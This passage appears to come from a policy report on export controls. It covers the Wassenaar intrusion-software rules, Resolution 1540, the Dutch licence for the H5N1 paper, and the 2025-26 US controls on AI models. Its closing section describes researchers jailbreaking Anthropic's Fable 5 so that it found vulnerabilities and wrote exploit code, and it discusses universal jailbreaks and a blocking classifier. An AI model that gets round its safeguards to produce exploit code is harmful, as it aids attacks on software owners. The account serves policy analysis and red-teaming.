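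The 2022 list, for example, covers computers rated above 70 weighted teraflops, a measure of how many trillion 64-bit calculations they can perform per second. A design for sharing work among processors could be "required" to reach that speed, but a drawing of the cabinet would not be. The threshold for development and production technology is lower, at 24 weighted teraflops, so exporting a computer's design might require a licence even when exporting the computer itself would not.

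The note excludes technology in the public domain, meaning technology made available without restrictions on its further distribution. It also excludes basic scientific research, which is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The exclusion for basic research is narrower than the American exclusion for fundamental research, which also covers applied work that scientists intend to publish.

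The General Software Note excludes from control public-domain software and most mass-market software that customers can install without much help. Encryption software qualifies only for the public-domain exclusion. The United States was stricter in the 1990s, when it required licences for encryption programs that anyone could download.

### Email, downloads and cloud storage

A 2005 EU Council paper, EU Monitor's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means*, reported that reviews of member states' practice had found difficulties in applying these rules to information that crosses a border without a physical shipment. It also noted that the United States had proposed guidance for the Wassenaar members. They adopted it the next year.

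The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) called such controls "critical to the credibility and effectiveness" of a national system. It advised governments to define clearly what counts as a transfer and to make companies and universities keep records of the technology they send under licence. Inspecting these records later helps officials check exporters who applied for a licence, but someone who never applied may have kept none.

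The EU copies the shared controls into its own list, which is directly binding in every member state. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) is the version published that November. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, exporting includes sending listed software or technology outside the EU by email or other electronic means, making it available online to someone outside the EU, and describing the technology over the telephone. National authorities issue the licences and punish violations. Britain kept the EU's 2009 regulation, which treats electronic transfers in much the same way.

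A company that puts a controlled file in a shared folder makes it available to anyone abroad who has access, although the EU definition does not mention cloud storage. It is less clear whether the company exports a file by storing it on a foreign server if only its staff in Europe can open it. Under British guidance, this depends on the location of the intended recipient rather than the server.

Neither system has a general equivalent of the American deemed export rule. A German engineer can usually explain listed technology to a Chinese colleague in Munich without a licence, though special rules apply if the engineer knows that the colleague will use it for certain weapons.

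### What the members added in 2013

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, researchers and journalists found that governments had used European spyware such as FinFisher against activists. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who later advised the American negotiators, called the intent of the resulting control "noble". She told The Parallax, in *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*, that it was meant to make it harder to sell malware and surveillance software to repressive regimes.

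The members defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and programs for tracking stolen devices.

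The members listed the systems and software used to create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but left intrusion software itself off the list. For a spyware company, the control covered the panel from which a police officer infects and monitors a phone, but not the program running on the phone. The members apparently did this so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code.

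However, a separate entry covered technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher could therefore send an attack program abroad without a licence but might need one to explain how to write it.

### Why defenders objected

Much of the argument concerned exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Criminals use them to break in, while researchers write them to prove to a manufacturer that a flaw is real. Exploits written for either purpose typically defeat a countermeasure and change the path of a program, as the definition describes. The computer scientists Bratus, Locasto and Shubina warned in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of “Intrusion Software” and “Controlled Items”* (2014) that the two-step structure would endanger both research and defence.

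Symantec, FireEye and other security companies had a similar complaint about their own products, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. They said the definition covered legitimate products that attach themselves to a running system and modify its code, as many security programs do.

The public-domain exclusion was little help to researchers, because those who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish only after the flaw is fixed. They could have avoided the control by publishing at once, but that would have told criminals about the flaw before it was fixed. Reporting a flaw privately could also raise export questions. Many manufacturers receive reports at a shared email address, as SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement* noted, so a researcher can't know the nationality of everyone who will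 read one.

Some of these fears were about activities that governments did not want to restrict. But a researcher who faces criminal penalties has to go by the wording of the law. Just Security, a law and policy website, doubted that the wording could distinguish FinFisher from automatic updaters or information about security flaws.

### The American proposal and the 2017 exemptions

EU countries began applying the control at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a version that was stricter in practice. It had no exceptions for security research, and officials would by default have denied licenses for products that could use zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the manufacturer.

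According to SC Media, an American who found a flaw in a foreign company's software would have needed a licence to report it. Under the deemed export rule, a researcher might also have needed a licence to discuss the flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office. The department received nearly 300 comments, most of them critical. It dropped the proposal, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the text.

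The Wassenaar members agreed on the main changes to the intrusion software controls in December 2017. The technology entries no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it. They also no longer apply to cyber incident response, which means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. The members also narrowed the broad reference to operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and exempted software limited to installing updates authorised by the system's owner.

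CyberScoop reported Moussouris's view that researchers doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad. This was somewhat too generous, because the exemptions for disclosure and incident response cover technology, meaning know-how, while the separate entry for software has none. A commercial program that launches simulated attacks to test a company's defences can still need a licence. However, the changes dealt with the most damaging problem, which was licensing rules that covered private bug reports. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, accepted that an arms-control regime should cover digital weapons, even though many security professionals disliked the arrangement.

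The United States applied the control on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to it. The Commerce Department added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send most of these products to most countries without an individual licence. Sales to government customers in countries of concern generally still need an individual licence. The exception is unavailable if exporters know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product against a computer system without the system owner's permission.

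### Function and permission

Attackers and defenders use much the same techniques to break into computers, so a definition based on what software does will cover both. The usual difference is that defenders have the owner's permission. The 2017 exemption for updates and the American rule both rely on that permission, while the exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response depend on who receives the information and why.

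These distinctions protect defenders better, but they are harder to check. An engineer can examine a program to find out what it does, but not whose computer a customer plans to attack. A rule based on the exporter's knowledge also works poorly against a seller who avoids asking questions.

A numerical threshold, like the one for computers, avoids the need to judge what a product is for. But under the arrangement's formula, a processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it is at other arithmetic. There was no comparable measure for spyware, since a short program can do as much damage as a long one.

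### Hacking Team and the spyware trade

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments a program called Remote Control System, which could read messages and record calls on a target's computer or phone. In 2014 researchers linked the program to attacks on Ethiopian journalists. That autumn the Italian government, citing human rights, required the company to seek permission for all its exports. It relaxed the restriction after the company lobbied officials.

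When the EU control took effect, Italy gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it sell to dozens of countries without separate approval for each customer. In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files, including invoices and emails that revealed sales to governments such as Sudan's. Italy revoked the global licence in March 2016, and the company then needed individual permission to sell outside the EU.

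Italian officials had the power to restrict Hacking Team before the leak but had mostly chosen not to use it. The public learned who the company's customers were through stolen data rather than an inspection or a licensing report. The revocation probably made business harder, but the leak had also embarrassed customers and exposed the company's code, so its later decline is weak evidence of the export rule's effect.

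A new owner bought the company in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In October 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky identified Memento's spyware in attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus, and Memento's chief executive confirmed that the company had made it.

There is some evidence that other sellers avoided the control. VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits to governments, said the new restrictions applied to its products, and it was widely believed to be considering a move to a country outside the arrangement, according to the Internet Governance Project. In 2015 its founder instead opened a similar business, Zerodium, in the United States, which was a member but did not apply the control until 2022. The founder may have had other reasons to choose the United States, such as being near American government customers.

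In at least one major case, German prosecutors in 2023 charged four former executives of FinFisher's makers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. They alleged that the company had concealed the sale by using a Bulgarian firm and a false customer. Campaign groups had filed a criminal complaint after outside researchers found the spyware on a website aimed at Turkish opposition supporters.

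Officials can refuse to license the export of software on the control list, but they do not have to. Israel's defence ministry, for example, approved the sale of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

No good measure shows whether the trade as a whole shrank. EU countries authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024 and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), but these totals cover every kind of dual-use item. Individual cases suggest that some companies closed or moved while demand continued.

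In 2021 the EU added a rule that may require exporters to get a licence for unlisted surveillance technology if it could be used for repression or serious human rights violations. The European Commission was reviewing that rule in 2026 as part of a wider evaluation, according to its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*.

### Updating the lists without Russia

The consensus rule became a much bigger problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Other members wanted tighter controls on advanced technology, partly to keep it from Russia, but Russia could veto them. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* says Russia used its veto to block updates. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) more cautiously attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour.

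Russia has not blocked every change. In December 2025 the members revised entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they thought were no longer militarily important. Their discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell exactly which proposals Russia refused. But the controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, which other governments adopted separately, have much greater strategic value than those on parachutes.

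Several governments first acted alone. Hogan Lovells names seven EU countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, that adopted national lists of emerging technologies. These lists differed, so an exporter refused in one country might find a supplier in another. EU law partly addresses this by letting one member state require licences for items on another's national list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, but exempted many exports to countries with equivalent rules.

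The EU then added common controls to its own list. The Commission may amend that list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes or under treaties. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these commitments as a sufficient legal basis, even though the arrangement as a whole had not adopted them. The new entries, known as the 500 series, took effect in November 2025.

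Britain made similar changes shortly afterwards. It moved its controls on sensitive emerging technologies into a matching 500 series and added new entries, including some for chipmaking equipment, according to Global Sanctions' *UK amends export control regulations* (2025). Matching numbers and wording make it easier for companies to comply in both places, and harder for a buyer to exploit differences between the two sets of rules.

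The EU and Britain both continued this approach in 2026. A further EU update took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from an export-software company. The update added more chipmaking equipment and integrated circuits, certain software libraries for information security, and technology for developing compressors for gas turbine engines. According to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), which reproduces the official notice, British regulations adopting the 2025 Wassenaar changes were due to take effect on 1 December, along with further controls on advanced computing and chipmaking.

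Countries can adopt matching national lists without Russia's agreement, but those controls apply in fewer countries than the official Wassenaar list. Some non-members copy the official list, so they will not automatically adopt the 500 series. The arrangement's members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026, and Russia could still veto changes to the official list.

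## Resolution 1540, the Australia Group and the bird flu papers

Countries outside the missile regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement don't have to follow the rules of those groups. In 2004 the UN Security Council tried to close this gap with Resolution 1540, which ordered every state to control the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons technology. In 2012 the Dutch government told a virologist that he needed an export licence to publish a paper on bird flu. A Dutch court agreed, citing the resolution.

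### An order to every state

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind all UN members, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that adopting a resolution was quicker than negotiating a treaty. But the resolution did not authorise force, so its success would depend largely on whether a monitoring committee and supportive governments could get other states to carry it out.

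The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is mainly about non-state actors, meaning people or organisations acting without a state's lawful authority. It forbids states to help such actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transfer or use these weapons, or to assist or finance anyone who tries. A separate paragraph requires every state to secure "related materials", police its borders and control exports, with penalties for violations.

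In Resolution 1540, "related materials" include technology as well as materials and equipment. The technology must be useful for designing, developing, producing or using the weapons, and must also be covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or appear on a national control list. The resolution has no list of its own and only calls on states to develop their own "when necessary". It doesn't mention email, teaching or publication, so each government has had to decide how far the duty extends to information.

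The Council also set up a committee of all its members and asked each state to report to the committee within six months on the steps it had taken or planned. The Council "decides" that states shall have the laws but uses the weaker "calls upon" for the reports. The committee's first term was two years, and the Council has extended it several times, currently until 30 November 2032. The committee has no inspectors, and a state's report can show that it has a law without showing that anyone enforces it.

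The Australia Group's guidelines cover intangible transfers, so its membership of 42 is a rough minimum for the number of states that control them. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) reports that many other countries have introduced export controls since 2004, and that some, such as Singapore and the Philippines, have adopted the group's lists. But a customs service that is good at finding chemicals in a shipping container may have no way of detecting information sent by email.

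### The Australia Group

UN investigators looking into reports of chemical attacks during the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s found that some of the ingredients and equipment had come from Western countries. In 1985, 15 states and the European Commission began to coordinate their export controls as the Australia Group, with Australia as permanent chair. The group began to cover biological weapons in 1991. It is still informal and makes decisions by consensus, but Russia is not a member and so cannot veto them. Brockmann considers it the most consistent of the four main export control regimes at agreeing changes to its lists, though it has had no major reform for a decade.

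The group's five lists cover the ingredients of chemical weapons, equipment for chemical plants, biological equipment such as fermenters, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The two equipment lists also cover related technology and software. In 2002 the members agreed to control intangible transfers of knowledge. As under Wassenaar, information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

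Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government should refuse to export an item if it judges that the recipient intends to use it for chemical or biological weapons, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Members also need catch-all controls for unlisted items, as in the missile regime.

A "no undercut" rule is meant to stop a refused buyer from turning to a supplier in another member country. If Germany refuses to let a company abroad buy a fermenter, France may license the sale of a similar one to the same company only after consulting Germany. France can approve the sale even if Germany objects. The rule does not cover refusals of unlisted items, and the duty to consult ends when the original refusal expires or Germany withdraws it.

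This rule seems to work less well for information. It applies to "essentially identical" exports, which the guidelines define in terms of biological agents, chemicals and equipment, without mentioning technology or software, so it is unclear whether a member must consult before licensing know-how that another member has refused. Officials would also find it harder to judge whether two training courses are essentially identical than whether two fermenters are.

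Brockmann argues that concern about proliferation has shifted towards know-how that moves through international scientific cooperation. He wants the Australia Group to explain the limits of lists and put more emphasis on controls that don't depend on lists. Such controls would be easier to apply to new technology, but researchers would find it harder to know in advance what needs a licence. Some developing countries are already suspicious of the export control regimes, and China has sponsored three UN resolutions on the peaceful use of technology that criticise the regimes.

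### Two papers on ferrets

In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for flu in humans. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, although the true death rate was probably lower because mild cases often go unrecorded. The virus rarely spread between people, and the teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily.

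Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta that September and sent a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded Fouchier's work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December the board recommended that the journals publish them without details that could help someone misuse the research. The board had no legal power to require this, as Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

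The board wanted the missing details to go to scientists who genuinely needed them. One laboratory was in the Netherlands, and the journals had readers worldwide. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014), no authority was both able and willing to choose who should receive the details.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February recommended publishing both papers in full. In March the advisory board considered revised versions and changed its advice, voting unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's.

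The majority thought that knowing the specific mutations might help health officials watch for a dangerous strain in nature. They also worried that countries would stop sharing virus samples if scientists elsewhere kept the results to themselves. The minority thought Fouchier's revised paper still contained information that someone could soon misuse. Both groups had read the same paper and heard the same evidence, so further review might not have narrowed their disagreement.

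### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had meanwhile turned to export control law. The EU's export control list includes highly pathogenic H5 viruses and the technology for developing or producing them. On 7 March the health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about Fouchier's virus outside the EU required a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). *Science* is based in Washington, so sending it the final manuscript would count as an export.

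Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, saying his team was "convinced we do not need one" (CIDRAP, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). A deliberate violation could have brought six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He applied under protest after a closed meeting between officials and international experts, and the government granted the licence on 27 April. According to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017), no European government had previously required an export permit for a manuscript. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

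Fouchier's employer went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. Its lawyers argued that his methods were in the public domain because earlier papers had described them, and that the work was basic scientific research. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It reasoned that preventing proliferation was a priority of the EU regulation, so judges should interpret the exemptions narrowly.

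The court found that the public-domain exemption did not apply because Fouchier had gone beyond known methods, and it took the willingness of *Science* to publish the paper as a sign that the work was new. Almost any paper that a good journal accepts would fail this test, so the exemption would protect only scientists who repeat published information.

The court also held that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, so the research was not basic. It added that researchers can't decide for themselves whether their work qualifies, because that would undermine the state's duties under Resolution 1540. American law gives scientists more protection here, since the Commerce Department's fundamental research exclusion can also cover applied work.

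In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the work was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence. The court held that Fouchier had suffered no harm that needed a remedy, because he had received his licence, and that the lower court should not have heard the case. As a result, a scientist who applies for a licence and gets it can't then challenge the need for it.

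Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that a scientist could still bring a case before applying for a licence or after being refused one. He added that most people involved thought the licence requirement still stood. The government evidently agreed, since it told parliament during the 2015–16 session that researchers must check whether they need an export licence before they publish. Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official publications service, published the government's answers.

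### Should a journal article count as an export?

The best argument for requiring export licenses for articles is that biologists increasingly need instructions more than samples. With modern genetic techniques, a laboratory may be able to make a virus it once would have had to obtain from someone else. A government that licenses shipments of a dangerous virus but ignores directions for making it would control the less important export. Van der Bruggen (2015) noted in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that the Dutch government also had no other legal means of stopping publication.

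Fouchier replied that anyone with bad intentions could already find the methods in earlier papers. Enemark answers that an article also gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, so the reader needs less time and skill. The US government made much the same argument about *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article in 1979. The argument applies more strongly to Fouchier's paper, which reported new experiments as well as older methods.

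However, requiring a licence for publication is hard to reconcile with how scientists communicate. In principle, a Dutch scientist publishing in a Dutch journal exports nothing, but readers abroad may see the article within minutes. Van der Bruggen thought such an article might therefore need a licence, and neither court had addressed the point. The same problem arises with emails, conference talks and informal conversations. Fouchier, for example, had announced his main result in Malta six months before anyone in the government mentioned a permit.

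The demand also came very late. Fouchier had followed the safety rules for his laboratory, and nobody had told him he was breaking any others. By the time the government intervened, reviewers and advisers on both sides of the Atlantic had read the paper. Refusing a licence would have kept the details from most scientists, but the virus would still have been in a freezer in Rotterdam. Van der Bruggen had helped advise the government to consider possible misuse from the funding stage onwards and to have an independent commission that scientists could consult, but the government chose to rely on its existing offices.

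A government that keeps secret how it made a dangerous virus may look as though it has a weapons programme. Countries where H5N1 circulates might also stop supplying samples if they don't receive the results.

These arguments depend on publication having substantial benefits, which some experts doubted. The advisory board's chairman, Paul Keim, said he was "not confident at all" that health officials could spot an emerging virus in time to stop it. The danger was also uncertain. Research on past weapons programmes suggests that a written method is often not enough, because success also depends on an organisation's management and on skills that are hard to pass on. Scientists also disagreed about whether Fouchier's virus would spread as easily among people as it did among ferrets.

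Enemark objects that the EU rules let the Dutch government only refuse the licence or allow full publication. He proposes a permit for "targeted export", under which scientists could send the complete findings to a list of approved recipients. That would solve the problem the American board faced in 2011, but it would require trusting every recipient. Enemark would also send the findings to diplomats from every member state of the biological weapons convention, to avoid suspicion between governments. The system might keep a method from terrorists for a time, but it would give the method to any government with a secret weapons programme.

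### What followed publication

Nobody is publicly known to have used either paper to make a weapon. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence against a risk that was always thought to be unlikely and very severe. The papers' larger effect was on policy. The debate was at first about whether terrorists might read the results, but it soon shifted to whether a virus might escape from a laboratory, and the American government began to focus on which experiments it should fund.

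In February 2013 the US health department adopted a framework for funding experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Among other conditions, the virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question. The department also had to expect that scientists would share the results broadly. This made experiments whose results would have to stay secret ineligible for funding, which avoided the Dutch problem of deciding what to do with a finished paper.

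In 2014 American government laboratories reported several accidents, including shipments of live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox samples. That October the White House paused funding for research expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The health department ended its pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review system.

Only four projects went through that review in the next seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might produce an enhanced pathogen of the kind the review covered. Epstein suggests that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the system missed most of the relevant research, and he finds neither explanation reassuring.

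President Trump ordered a stricter approach in May 2025, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* followed on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that has one of seven effects on a biological agent and could seriously harm society. The effects include making an agent spread more easily and changing which species it can infect. The policy would almost certainly bar federal funding for repeating the 2011 experiments.

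A new independent body must review any project that might have one of these effects before an agency can fund it. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the body may audit up to a quarter of those declared to fall into neither. This could catch some of the projects that the earlier system seems to have missed. A scientist who unexpectedly produces a more dangerous agent must stop and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to do so can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

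The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The funding suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 continues at each agency until its guidance and the new review system are in place.

The policy restricts publication much less than experiments. It suggests that journals consider extra review for papers on potentially dangerous work, and the funding agency may set conditions on how scientists share information. Research institutions are supposed to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. But the policy does not require a licence to publish. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal preparedness office, the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

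The policy's reach also depends on federal money. Institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though refusing may hurt their chances of getting funds later. The policy states that stopping all such research would take a new law. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports infectious disease experts' concern that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* (2025) had already argued that cautious regulation and public hostility were deterring scientists from studying how flu viruses might evolve.

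### Biological data and AI

The 2026 policy does not restrict most computer work. Scientists may use federal money to build biological models and design new forms of biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Under the Dutch approach, by contrast, a description of a virus could itself need a licence. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

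Some researchers want controls earlier, on the training data for biological AI models. In February 2025 the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many kinds of organisms, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the published model further on viral sequences. Anyone could do this because the sequences and the model's weights were publicly available.

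In February 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that governments control access to a small share of new biological data and leave the rest open. The strictest controls would cover data that could teach a model what makes a virus more transmissible or more deadly. Concentrating on new data makes sense, since nobody can recall sequences that laboratories around the world have already copied. But someone would have to judge how dangerous a dataset is before its owners share it, and the American board's 12–6 vote shows how much experts can disagree about a single paper. Controlled access would also slow scientists who need the same data to develop vaccines.

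AI companies have backed a control on a physical product instead. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed an open letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA online to screen orders and keep records. They warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from "bad actors". Someone who learned a dangerous method from a chatbot or a journal might still have to order DNA from one of these companies, and screening could flag the order before it shipped.

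## US export controls on AI models, 2025 and 2026

The US government has applied export law to AI models twice. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list, then dropped the rule before any company had to comply. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

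### The 2025 control on model weights

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned computer chips, but it also created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies would need authorisation to send such weights to a broad set of countries. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception to deploy their models in most places.

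In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by saying it expected better models to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and to help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. It gave the example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could supply laboratory protocols and help with troubleshooting.

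The threshold fits that example poorly. Developers can count training operations fairly easily, but the count doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A specialised biological model could be dangerous after far less training than a general chatbot needs, and the entry would not have covered it.

Open-weight models were exempt because Commerce's dual-use rules generally don't control published information. *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the training-compute threshold would also rise as developers published larger models. If the most advanced published model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a company could have exported a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations without a licence. A company could also build a private model on published weights, but in this example it would lose the exemption if its extra training exceeded 5 × 10^25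 operations, a quarter of the published model's total.

Requiring a licence for a model weaker than one anyone can download would achieve little. But the exemption also let a developer remove its best model from control by publishing it, which released its competitors' comparable models too. Commerce had closed a similar gap for files for making guns in 2020 by keeping them under control even after someone posted them online.

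The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) treated using a model differently from possessing its weights. Approved data centres abroad could still offer access to models through an API, the connection over which a customer's software sends prompts and receives answers, but they had to secure that connection against attempts to extract the model.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS stopped enforcing it and promised a replacement. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that BIS had still not removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, though it planned to do so by the end of September 2026.

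### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use and blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses such letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a named export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world, including those living in the United States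 and Anthropic's own employees.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access during an evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

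Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had wanted to block Fable for Americans too, and had known that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. This has some support, because an unnamed official had told Axios that the model must stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which is a reason to keep it from everyone.

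On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees, could use Mythos again, as could Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable remained restricted. The government thus restored access to the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if its main concern was who could use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to his letter as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

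Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on the release of its current and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

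### The bypass that alarmed the government

The government never published a full explanation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

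Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back, but the tests included competitors' models, so others could check the results. If the results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

The government may have been more worried about what the next jailbreak would reveal. Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model behind filters. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, could have given any Fable customer much of that ability. Nobody had found one, but Anthropic expected somebody eventually would. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model under the government's standard, since none can make its safeguards perfect.

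Administration officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. According to Axios, they said the company had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

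Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. Anthropic says that researchers at the center tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That opinion makes the order's urgency harder to understand, though the order may still have been necessary, since strong safeguards can fail.

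Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### The powers Lutnick cited

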